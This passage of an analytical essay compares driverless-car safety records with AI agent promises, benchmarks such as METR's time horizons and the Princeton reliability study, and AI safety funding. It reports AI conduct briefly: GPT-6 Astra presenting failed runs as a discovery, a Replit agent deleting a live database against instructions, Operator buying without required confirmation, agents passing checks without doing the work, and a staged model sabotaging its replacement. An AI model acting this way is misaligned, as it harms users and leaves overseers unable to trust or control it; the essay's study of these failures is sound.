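More worryingly, some problems have recurred after Waymo tried to fix them. Similar freeway incidents occurred in May, and CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall over them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the November halt was Waymo's second on California freeways that year. Federal investigators are also asking why its cars continued to pass stopped school buses after a software update that should have prevented it. Most of the violations came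 after the update. The investigators are separately examining a January collision with a child near a school in Santa Monica.

Cars that share software tend to share mistakes. Three such cars entered the same closure on Highway 101, and earlier, two Waymos hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. Human drivers make mistakes constantly, but they seldom all make the same one on the same day. The usual formulas treat each failure as independent, so they can understate the chance of many cars in a fleet failing on the same day.

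### Tesla's first driverless miles

In 2019 Tesla reported just one autonomous journey on California's roads, of 12 miles, with no disengagements. It instead gathered data from its customers' cars, in which the driver remained responsible. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company, says Tesla removed safety monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026 and estimates that the robotaxis had covered nearly 2 million driverless miles by the end of September.

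In July Tesla announced more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The distance was too short to establish much, since human drivers would have had about a 29 per cent chance of covering it without an injury crash, at the rate Waymo gives for Austin. The claim also depends on what Tesla counts as "notable", because Motorhead finds three driverless crashes a month in the federal reports from May to July, then nine in August and six in September.

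Motorhead's title goes too far in the other direction. Companies have to report scrapes that most human drivers would never mention to the police, so 24 incidents in 2 million miles cannot be compared directly with police statistics. The new Cybercab's record needs the same care. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in two months, but Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened during driverless operation at about 8 km/h or less. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in higher-speed trials with test drivers.

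Five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, three of them since January, happened while a remote operator was driving. In most cases, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Motorhead found no crashes with a remote operator driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. A fleet that uses remote drivers may still be safe, but outsiders cannot judge how autonomous it is without knowing how often it uses them. According to NHTSA (2026), a notice from the federal road safety agency, officials are considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. They have not yet decided whether to investigate.

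### Why pay for reliability?

Waymo is the strongest case against the idea that promises of autonomy mainly fund demonstrations. Demonstrations helped persuade Google's founders to invest, and Google then paid for more than a decade of testing, simulation and cautious expansion. No company publishes how it divides spending between new abilities and reliability. But a business that sells rides to the public every day has to complete nearly all of them, so much of Waymo's engineering must have gone into preventing rare failures.

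Liability gave it a reason, because a company that removes the driver becomes the obvious defendant after a crash. When a car has a safety driver, the company can share the blame, as happened in Tempe, where Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Rinehart thinks product liability law has generally coped well with new car technology, which would make liability a credible threat. But Cruise also removed its drivers, so liability cannot explain why the two companies turned out so differently.

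Permits explain more about what companies did after something went wrong. California could take Cruise off the road in a day, and it could bar Waymo from freeways without closing its whole business. A regulator can more easily use a narrow penalty like the freeway ban. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) extends this approach by allowing limits on a fleet's size, location, speed or the weather it drives in. The rules also require a structured safety case and, for ordinary cars, 50,000 test miles at each phase, which is far too few to establish a crash rate.

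Companies that want to charge for rides in California need approval from a second regulator, the state's Public Utilities Commission. In August, the commission approved a filing that Waymo had first submitted in January (CPUC, 2026). Such delays are expensive, which gives companies a financial reason to invest in a good safety record. The pressure is weaker if a company can operate elsewhere. Uber moved its cars to Arizona in 2016 after a permit dispute with California, and Tesla runs driverless cars in Texas but still cannot offer paid driverless rides in California.

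Reputation probably mattered as well. Waymo voluntarily published its comparison with human drivers, and NetChoice now uses the results to argue for the industry. This gives Waymo a commercial reason to maintain good results, but only on the outcomes listed in the table.

An owner's patience may matter most, because reliability takes years to pay off. Alphabet's "Other Bets", the division that includes Waymo, has lost more than $30 billion since 2016, according to the newsletter ARPU. Uber, Lyft, Ford and Volkswagen all gave up sooner. But GM was patient too. It spent $10 billion on Cruise and might have continued if Cruise had been honest with its regulators. Waymo's progress may also explain some of Alphabet's support, because it is easier to be patient when the product is working.

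Waymo is also one survivor among dozens of companies, and people study it, as they studied Stanley, because it succeeded. The 62 companies that reported test miles in California in 2019 had all raised money on broadly the same promise. Most never ran a driverless service, so there were no service failures to count.

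## Promises and tests of AI agents

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program around it, called a scaffold, which gives the model tools such as a web browser. The model chooses an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until it decides that it has reached its goal. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent can delete files and spend money, so its mistakes can do damage before anyone notices them.

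Companies that build these systems have been announcing dates for them, as car makers did.

| Date | Who | Promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, possibly as early as 2026 | By late 2026 models had helped to solve long-open mathematical problems, but none met one small employer's standard for office work |
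| January 2025 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | The first agents might join the workforce in 2025 | Coding assistants became popular, usually with a person checking their work |
| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI | An automated research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI declared the goal met that month |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Not yet due |

Amodei and Altman said only that these things might happen, so it is hard to call either of them wrong. The promise of an intern was more specific. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It does not specify how often the system has to succeed.

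Ten weeks later, OpenAI published a success rate in a follow-up report on agents in its own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. Both of OpenAI's statements can be true, because a system may manage some three-day tasks and still fail half of those that take an afternoon. But the company based its claim to have met its goal on what agents can do, and the later figure shows that they often need supervision.

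These promises support enormous investment, though only part of it pays for research. The largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, which are used to train new models but also to answer customers' questions and run ordinary business software. Counting all of that as research on agents would repeat the mistake of counting the whole transport technology budget of 1991 as spending on the automated highway. A much narrower measure is the computing used by researchers' own agents, which according to Udinmwen costs up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users, or more than $5 million per person in a working year.

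### Benchmarks as demonstrations

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring the results. Companies launch models with benchmark scores, much as General Motors launched cars with its travelling shows. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* begins with scores of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 99.9 per cent on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-3; and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

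A benchmark is better evidence than DARPA's display of five finishers at the Pentagon, because its score includes the failures. But the score depends heavily on the choice of tasks, and an average can hide weaknesses that matter to a particular user.

The same launch page advertises GPT-6 Astra for everyday chores, such as filling in forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar. The closest test to these is OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent, compared with 65.7 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half the time. This is a real improvement, but the score is far below the near-perfect ones at the top of the page, and a business could not leave its customer records to an agent that got more than a quarter of such jobs wrong.

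The choice of tasks can be sensible and still limit what a benchmark shows. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They deliberately left out government and real estate because they wanted to track the best models where those models are worth the most money, so a housing office would learn little from the results. They rank OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first but note in their headline that it is bad at software engineering, so the overall ranking is a poor guide for a company looking for an automated programmer. Each field has an average of only 19 tasks, so one task can change a field's score by about five points.

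Most benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark. Such tasks also suit reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds a clear acceleration on several measures since 2024 but warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. The teams in DARPA's races had a similar incentive to build vehicles for the kind of course DARPA had announced.

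The most famous benchmark result is a graph from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that researchers, engineers and businesspeople have shared it widely, often to suggest that AI may soon replace many office workers. It quotes Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". People use the graph much as they used Futurama, to make a distant future seem close, although the graph is based on measurements.

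### What the time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation produces the graph.

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on an estimate instead.
2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got past the automatic check without really doing the work, and they correct the scores.
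4. METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50 per cent time horizon is the point at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The horizon measures difficulty, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for ten hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave a horizon of about 110 minutes for leading models such as OpenAI's o3 and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found a shorter doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase in a year. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

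This progress surprised people who had no product to sell. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a January forecast that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra, who had since joined METR, considered the forecast much too conservative. The forecast ended up quite close to METR's November figure, although METR had changed the tasks. The March measurement was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the old benchmark had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

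A 50 per cent threshold is useful for finding the limit of what a model can do, but it is a poor guide to dependability, since an agent working at its horizon fails half the time. The horizon also does not show which tasks the agent will reliably complete and which it will fail. When METR tested GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

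METR also publishes horizons at 80 per cent success. In early 2026, the best of these was about 70 minutes, while the best 50 per cent horizon was around 12 hours. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. If one task in 50 had a wrong answer key, even a perfect agent would score only 98 per cent. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50 and 80 per cent trends have been alike, but nobody has tested this at 99 per cent.

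Two reanalyses support the trend more than the exact numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same holds for the newest models, an estimate of 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

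The horizon also depends on the type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer. Horizons grew similarly in other areas, but those for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

METR added tasks that need judgement for its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

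### Agents on a company's own work

OpenAI's agents do much worse on the jobs the company's employees give them than benchmarks suggest. Their results vary greatly by type of work. Udinmwen reports that they succeeded on 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex programming tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that popular charts greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Naam estimates that on 1 September the best model had an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which implies about 9 minutes.

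The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from an index of other benchmarks, not from METR's measurements. Nearly three months later, METR's own measurements reached only about 27 hours at 50 per cent success, and the 80 per cent horizon must be shorter than that on the same tasks. Naam also compares models with matching scores on the index, which reduces the ratios to 33 and 41, though these are still large gaps.

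Judging by OpenAI's numbers, length is also a poor guide to difficulty in real work, and the type of task seems to matter more. OpenAI's agents finished nearly half of the tasks that took two to four hours, which is more than one might expect from an agent that is 80 per cent reliable only up to 12 minutes. Employees may also give harder jobs to better agents, so the success rate could stay low even as the agents improve.

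*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a more controlled test, in which Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The results were marked against the standard Epoch applies to employees, and a score of 100 per cent would mean that it could safely hand over the task. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

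Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every output if a person had submitted it, so the 65 per cent figure does not mean that the models could do that share of the work. In one task GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models. This was worse than leaving the experiment unfinished, because someone who read only the conclusion would have believed something false.

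In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, although the two scored roughly the same on Epoch's benchmark index. An overall benchmark score was evidently a weak guide to which model would be more useful in this office.

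The lack of any passes is partly due to how Epoch chose the tasks. By October it had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If evaluators drop each task that models learn to do, the remaining tasks will always make the models look unready. The chart task is a small example of an agent becoming dependable enough for an employer to use.

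### The Princeton reliability study

Epoch's test measured how good the work was, but not whether an agent would do equally well if asked again. In February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied this directly, using 12 measurements in four groups. They borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries that have to control failures.

| Property | What they measured | What they found |
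|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, used the same mix of actions, took them in the same order, and needed similar time and money | Outcomes varied a lot; agents chose similar actions but often in a different order |
| Robustness | Whether success rates held up when tools failed, data formats changed, or someone reworded the instructions | Most models coped well with failures and new formats; rewording still caused trouble for many |
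| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matched its success rate, whether it was more confident when right than when wrong, and a score combining the two | Confidence matched success better in newer models, but the ability to tell right from wrong answers mostly got worse on one benchmark |
| Safety | How often an agent broke a rule, and how serious the violations were | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

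The Princeton team tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and working with files, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

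Each agent did every task five times with the same instructions. The researchers then had an AI model write five other versions of the instructions, made tools fail at random one time in five, and changed the names and formats the agents encountered. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. Another AI model looked for rules the agent had broken, for example by issuing a refund without checking the customer's identity.

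Accuracy rose steadily across models released over 18 months. The overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average because an agent that does serious harm in 1 per cent of cases should not score well for behaving safely in the rest.

The version of the paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning adds a fifteenth model and reaches the same conclusion. In a summary for the public, Rabanser and colleagues say the models have become far more capable over two years but "only slightly more reliable".

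One of the measurements makes progress look slower than a user would find it. The preprint calculates the consistency of outcomes on each task as

1 − s² / (p × (1 − p))

where p is the share of runs that succeed and s² is the sample variance, a measure of how much the results differ. For five runs that each pass or fail, s² is always 1.25 times p × (1 − p) when the results are mixed. The formula therefore gives the same minimum score whether the agent succeeds once or four times. If all five runs succeed, or all five fail, the agent gets full marks. An agent that improves from no successes to four out of five drops from the best possible score to the worst, although most users would much prefer the improved agent. The score recovers only when the agent succeeds every time.

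This affects only one part of the overall score and does not explain why agents struggle with reworded instructions or are getting worse at recognising errors. The study also has more familiar limits. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, it used one scaffold for each, and an AI judge can make mistakes. The newest of the original 14 models came out in late 2025, which is old given how quickly the time horizons METR measures are growing.

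### Does capability bring reliability?

A common objection to the Princeton approach is that models will become reliable as they improve, without separate work on reliability. METR's original paper gives this some support, because it attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. An agent that keeps making errors it cannot repair is unlikely to finish a long task.

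The same improvement should make short tasks safer. Toby Ord assumed a constant failure rate, though he later abandoned that assumption. Under it, an agent with a 110-minute horizon completes 69 per cent of one-hour tasks, and one with a 27-hour horizon completes 97 per cent. Epoch's chart task and the falling number of broken rules in the Princeton study also fit this argument.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that capability guarantees reliability only when a model is almost always right. They expect models to remain far from that, because researchers will keep inventing harder benchmarks. This is a good reason to keep measuring reliability on hard tasks, but it matters less to an airline whose refunds are no harder to process than last year's. If a model's success rate on those refunds rises, it has become more reliable for the airline.

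The disagreement is therefore partly about definitions. If reliability includes how often an agent succeeds, better models have clearly become more reliable at tasks of a given difficulty. The Princeton team tried to remove the success rate from its measurements, and what was left, including whether anyone can tell when an agent will fail, has improved much less.

For some users, an agent's ability to flag its likely mistakes may also be worth more than extra accuracy. Say an airline's agent processes 1,000 refunds and gets 100 wrong. If it flags 150 doubtful cases and all 100 mistakes are among them, a clerk has to check only those 150. If it reports the same confidence for every refund, the clerk has to check all 1,000. The clerk would still have to check them all if the agent made only 30 mistakes, unless the airline was willing to accept those 30.

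Some evidence suggests that better models are not automatically easier to supervise. In the Princeton study, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same company, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Newer models were also mostly worse than older ones at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones on GAIA, although they were generally better at it on τ-bench.

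### How far the comparison with vehicles holds

Testing is much faster for software. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs it needs to evaluate one model should in theory take about a day, though repairs and checks usually extend that to a week or two. DARPA's PerceptOR programme completed 296 runs in three years. To show that its agent handles a particular refund correctly 99 per cent of the time, a company needs about 300 runs without a failure, which it could do in an afternoon. For short, checkable tasks, the effort of counting failures is therefore a weak excuse for not publishing them.

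Long tasks take more work to test. Timing a person on a 27-hour task takes more than three working days, and several people may have to attempt it. If no program can mark the result, an expert also has to read it. Agents are improving fastest on the work that is easiest to test, so companies may end up with excellent evidence about programming but very little about research judgement.

A person can also check an agent's work before it takes effect, as most programmers do with coding assistants. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10 per cent of tasks may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. Checking a draft is easier than supervising a driverless car because the reader has minutes or hours to find a mistake, rather than a second or two. But people who approve hundreds of good drafts may stop paying attention, as Uber's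 safety driver did in Tempe.

An agent's work is less uniform than driving. A taxi does roughly the same job on every trip, so Waymo can use its past miles to learn something about its future ones. The same agent might book a flight and then edit a database, and a good record on bookings is little help in predicting whether it will delete the wrong table. The Princeton tests covered ordinary faults but not deliberate attacks, which a company would also have to consider before giving an agent access to its accounts.

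Agents have already caused damage. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Earlier that year Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought some for $31.43 without asking for the confirmation its safeguards required. In a related failure, a chatbot that New York City launched for businesses in 2024 gave illegal advice, and ten journalists who asked it the same question got different wrong answers.

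Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measurements could have revealed all three weaknesses before release. This is plausible for the chatbot, since asking the same question ten times takes little effort and the journalists did just that. It is less certain for Replit, because testing for rare, destructive actions requires many runs in a realistic copy of a company's systems. The Princeton team also matched its measurements to these incidents afterwards and did not test the products.

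Outsiders also have less access to agents than to cars. Driverless taxis crash on public streets, and their operators have to report the crashes to the government, but agents do much of their work inside the companies that build them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which bears directly on promises of automated researchers. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but then removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

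## How money for AI safety research is raised and directed

METR could study research at Anthropic only because Anthropic gave it access. Funders also influence safety research, by deciding which questions researchers can afford to work on. The main funders are philanthropists, governments and the AI companies themselves.

Philanthropic funding is the easiest to count. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports that its grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, covers more funders and a wider range of work.

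| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million |
| Smaller funders | About $30 million | About $50 million |

These add up to about $550 million for 2025, nearly three-quarters of it from Coefficient Giving. Because the field depends so heavily on one organisation, it will tend to study what that organisation considers important.

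The 2026 total of about $1.8 billion is a rough forecast. The figure for Longview assumes it will give as much in the second half of the year as in the first. Berger warned in March that Coefficient Giving's AI grants might not rise dramatically in 2026, because its staff also wanted to spend time setting up new organisations that could use more money later. The $1 billion may therefore be too high.

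### Why the totals disagree

Estimates vary even for one funder in one year. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, an automated fact-checking page, repeats a figure of $28 million for Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in 2024, well below Berger's $46 million. The lower figure comes from an analysis of recorded grants, so it probably leaves out some that the funder had not yet published. The 2025 figures of $157 million and $400 million differ mostly in scope. Berger's figure covers technical research, while the bulletin counts all public grants from two funds, which also support work on AI governance.

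Adding government spending to the total can also count some money twice. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation, offered $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy gave the foundation $5 million of that, so adding the two funders' spending together counts a quarter of the programme's money twice.

The United Kingdom's Alignment Project also combines government, corporate and philanthropic support. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project has £27 million, of which £5.6 million comes from OpenAI, so the total is not all British government spending. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the Canadian and Australian governments also support it, as do two of the smaller philanthropic funders in the bulletin.

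AI companies do not publish comparable accounts of what they spend on safety, and the amount could easily exceed all the funding described above. Berger says safety researchers at large AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year. If a company employed 100 of them at $2 million each, their pay alone would be more than Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety research in 2025.

Even with better accounts, it would be hard to define what counts as safety spending. An engineer who teaches a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and a better product, so a company can classify the engineer's salary as either safety or product spending. Counting research papers instead of money raises the same problem, because safety's share of publications could look large or small depending on whether the count includes papers on accuracy, privacy or ordinary software faults.

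### A pledge of computing power

In 2023 OpenAI publicly pledged 20 per cent of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to do the research. Safety researchers need computing power because they often have to run or retrain large models to test an idea.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that it never came close to receiving the promised 20 per cent. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 and moved its work into the company's wider research (Goldman, 2024).

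The outcome resembles the car makers' unkept promises, except that the public could see for itself that General Motors had not delivered the product it promised. OpenAI had promised an input to its own research, and the public learned what had happened only because people close to the team talked to a journalist.

*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models and introduced safety monitoring that adds about a fifth to the computing required. The percentage matches the earlier pledge but does not fulfil it, because the monitoring covers systems that OpenAI is running now, whereas the Superalignment team was looking for ways to control future ones. It is still a substantial cost, and it suggests that OpenAI will spend more readily on protection it needs immediately than on research that may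 help later.

### What public programmes pay for

Governments have paid directly for research on assurance, most clearly through DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a presentation for prospective applicants, starts from the RAND study's figure of 11 billion test miles for driverless cars. By Neema's figures, that driving would take 500 years and cost $6 billion. DARPA wanted methods that would make most of it unnecessary.

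According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, machines are usually certified on the assumption that they will not learn or change once in service. The programme therefore sought evidence of safety both before and after release. Before release, engineers would use mathematical proof and simulation to show that the system was safe under stated conditions. After release, separate monitoring software would check whether those conditions still held and intervene if they did not. For example, if a ship's software had been shown to be safe only in clear weather, the monitoring software would have to detect fog.

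Neema gave applicants illustrative targets, using a driverless ship that had to avoid collisions and follow another vessel.

| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical trials needed, against 10,000 to 100,000 at the start | A tenth | A hundredth | A thousandth |
| Computing that the monitors add | 50 per cent | 30 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Demonstration | Simulation | Simulation | A physical stand-in for the ship |

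The last phase would leave between 10 and 100 physical trials. By the rule of three, even 100 trials without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent. Any further confidence would have to come from the proofs, simulations and monitors, so an error in any of them could matter more than anything the trials revealed.

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) gives the cost of the Assured Autonomy programme as $15.7 million in 2018 and $17.5 million in 2019, with $25.6 million planned for 2020. The three-year total is about six times what DARPA spent on its 2005 desert race, without adjusting for inflation. This is good evidence that the agency doesn't pay only for machines that do something new. However, spending on the wider AI project that contained the programme was growing faster, so the programme's share fell from 23 per cent to a planned 16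 per cent.

Assured Autonomy also kept DARPA's familiar practice of holding demonstrations, with one at the end of each phase. The more recent CLARA programme will tie milestone payments to demonstrations, reports and events that include competitive hackathons, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. This need not distort the research if the events test methods of assurance, for example by requiring a team to show that it reached the same confidence with a tenth of the trials. DARPA would learn little from watching a ship avoid a buoy that it could not have learned from the Autonomous Land Vehicle.

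The National Science Foundation (NSF) set stricter requirements. It told applicants to define safety precisely, state the conditions under which it would hold, and provide a way to determine how far the system met the definition. It wanted rigorous evidence from either mathematical proof or analysis backed by experiments. Its list of undesirable behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", so the programme covered more than breakdowns. Proposals for larger projects, which could receive up to $1.5 million, had to include a plan for experiments on a real system, or NSF would return them unread. The first awards came to $10.9 million, roughly half of the planned total.

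By contrast, the UK's Alignment Project focuses more on open questions than on certification. It calls for research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and on how to build systems that do not attempt them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists the topics roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The project drew more than 800 applicants. Reviewers shortlisted 101 on criteria such as relevance, feasibility and the strength of the team, then chose 60, about one in 13 of those who applied.

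The UK AI Security Institute describes three projects as examples, all with little popular appeal. In one, economists are studying the rules and incentives that might control an AI system's behaviour. In another, researchers are looking for a training method with more predictable results. In the third, the non-profit LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Slow safety research includes more than reliability testing, since none of these projects is mainly about counting failures.

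In June 2026 DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation set out a further programme for universities in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). One of its 15 research challenges concerns tests that predict how an AI agent will perform in real use, including the risk of "rare but catastrophic failures" as well as average performance. Another concerns failures that develop over many actions, where investigators need reliable records to find the original mistake. Such records could allow investigations similar to the one that followed the Uber crash in Tempe.

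### When one result is enough

Some of the most visible safety research demonstrates that an AI system is dangerous. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's own rules therefore required stronger safeguards.

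Such a test has the same logic as a desert race, since it establishes what a machine can do at least once. For misuse, that is close to what people need to know. An attacker can repeat an attempt until it works. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a system on each independent try, then over 50 tries the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92 per cent

A product that worked 5 per cent of the time would be useless to an ordinary customer but useful to a thief. Counting only a machine's successes is therefore reasonable when deciding whether to keep it away from criminals, but misleading when deciding whether to rely on it.

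Staged misbehaviour is harder to interpret. Suppose researchers give a model access to a fictional company's email and let it discover that the company plans to replace it. In three of 1,000 versions of the story, it sabotages its replacement. Those three cases prove that sabotage is possible and may help engineers understand its cause, but they don't show how often a model would do this in a real office, where such circumstances might be rare or common.

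The same experiment can provide both a striking story and a useful measurement if the researchers report all 1,000 runs and explain how they chose the scenarios. If they publish only the worst transcript, they are reporting selectively, as DARPA did when it displayed five finishers in the Pentagon courtyard, though DARPA was showing successes rather than failures. An army can wait for better evidence before it buys a truck, but a company that has just seen its model commit sabotage should probably act before it knows exactly how often this happens.

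According to Longterm Wiki, 68 per cent of the $28 million in technical safety grants recorded for 2024, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. Their share of Berger's larger total would be 41 per cent if none of the unrecorded grants went to such work and 80 per cent if all of them did. These figures do not show which kind of work has done better, because "evaluations" can mean either a dramatic test of whether a model can help to build a weapon or a patient study of how often it gives bad medical advice.

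Slow methods also have weaknesses. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* describes a search for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do, on the grounds that a quiz does not show how a model would answer a reworded question. A proof would be better than a quiz, but it covers only the property that someone has defined. Engineers can define a safe distance between two ships, but nobody has a comparable definition of an agent that never deceives its user. A programme that insisted on proof might therefore leave out some of the most important problems.

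### Safetywashing

A funder of safety benchmarks also needs to know whether a higher score represents progress that would not have happened anyway. *Safetywashing* (2024) collected dozens of models' results on many safety benchmarks and compared each benchmark's scores with the models' general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, and with the amount of computing used to train them.

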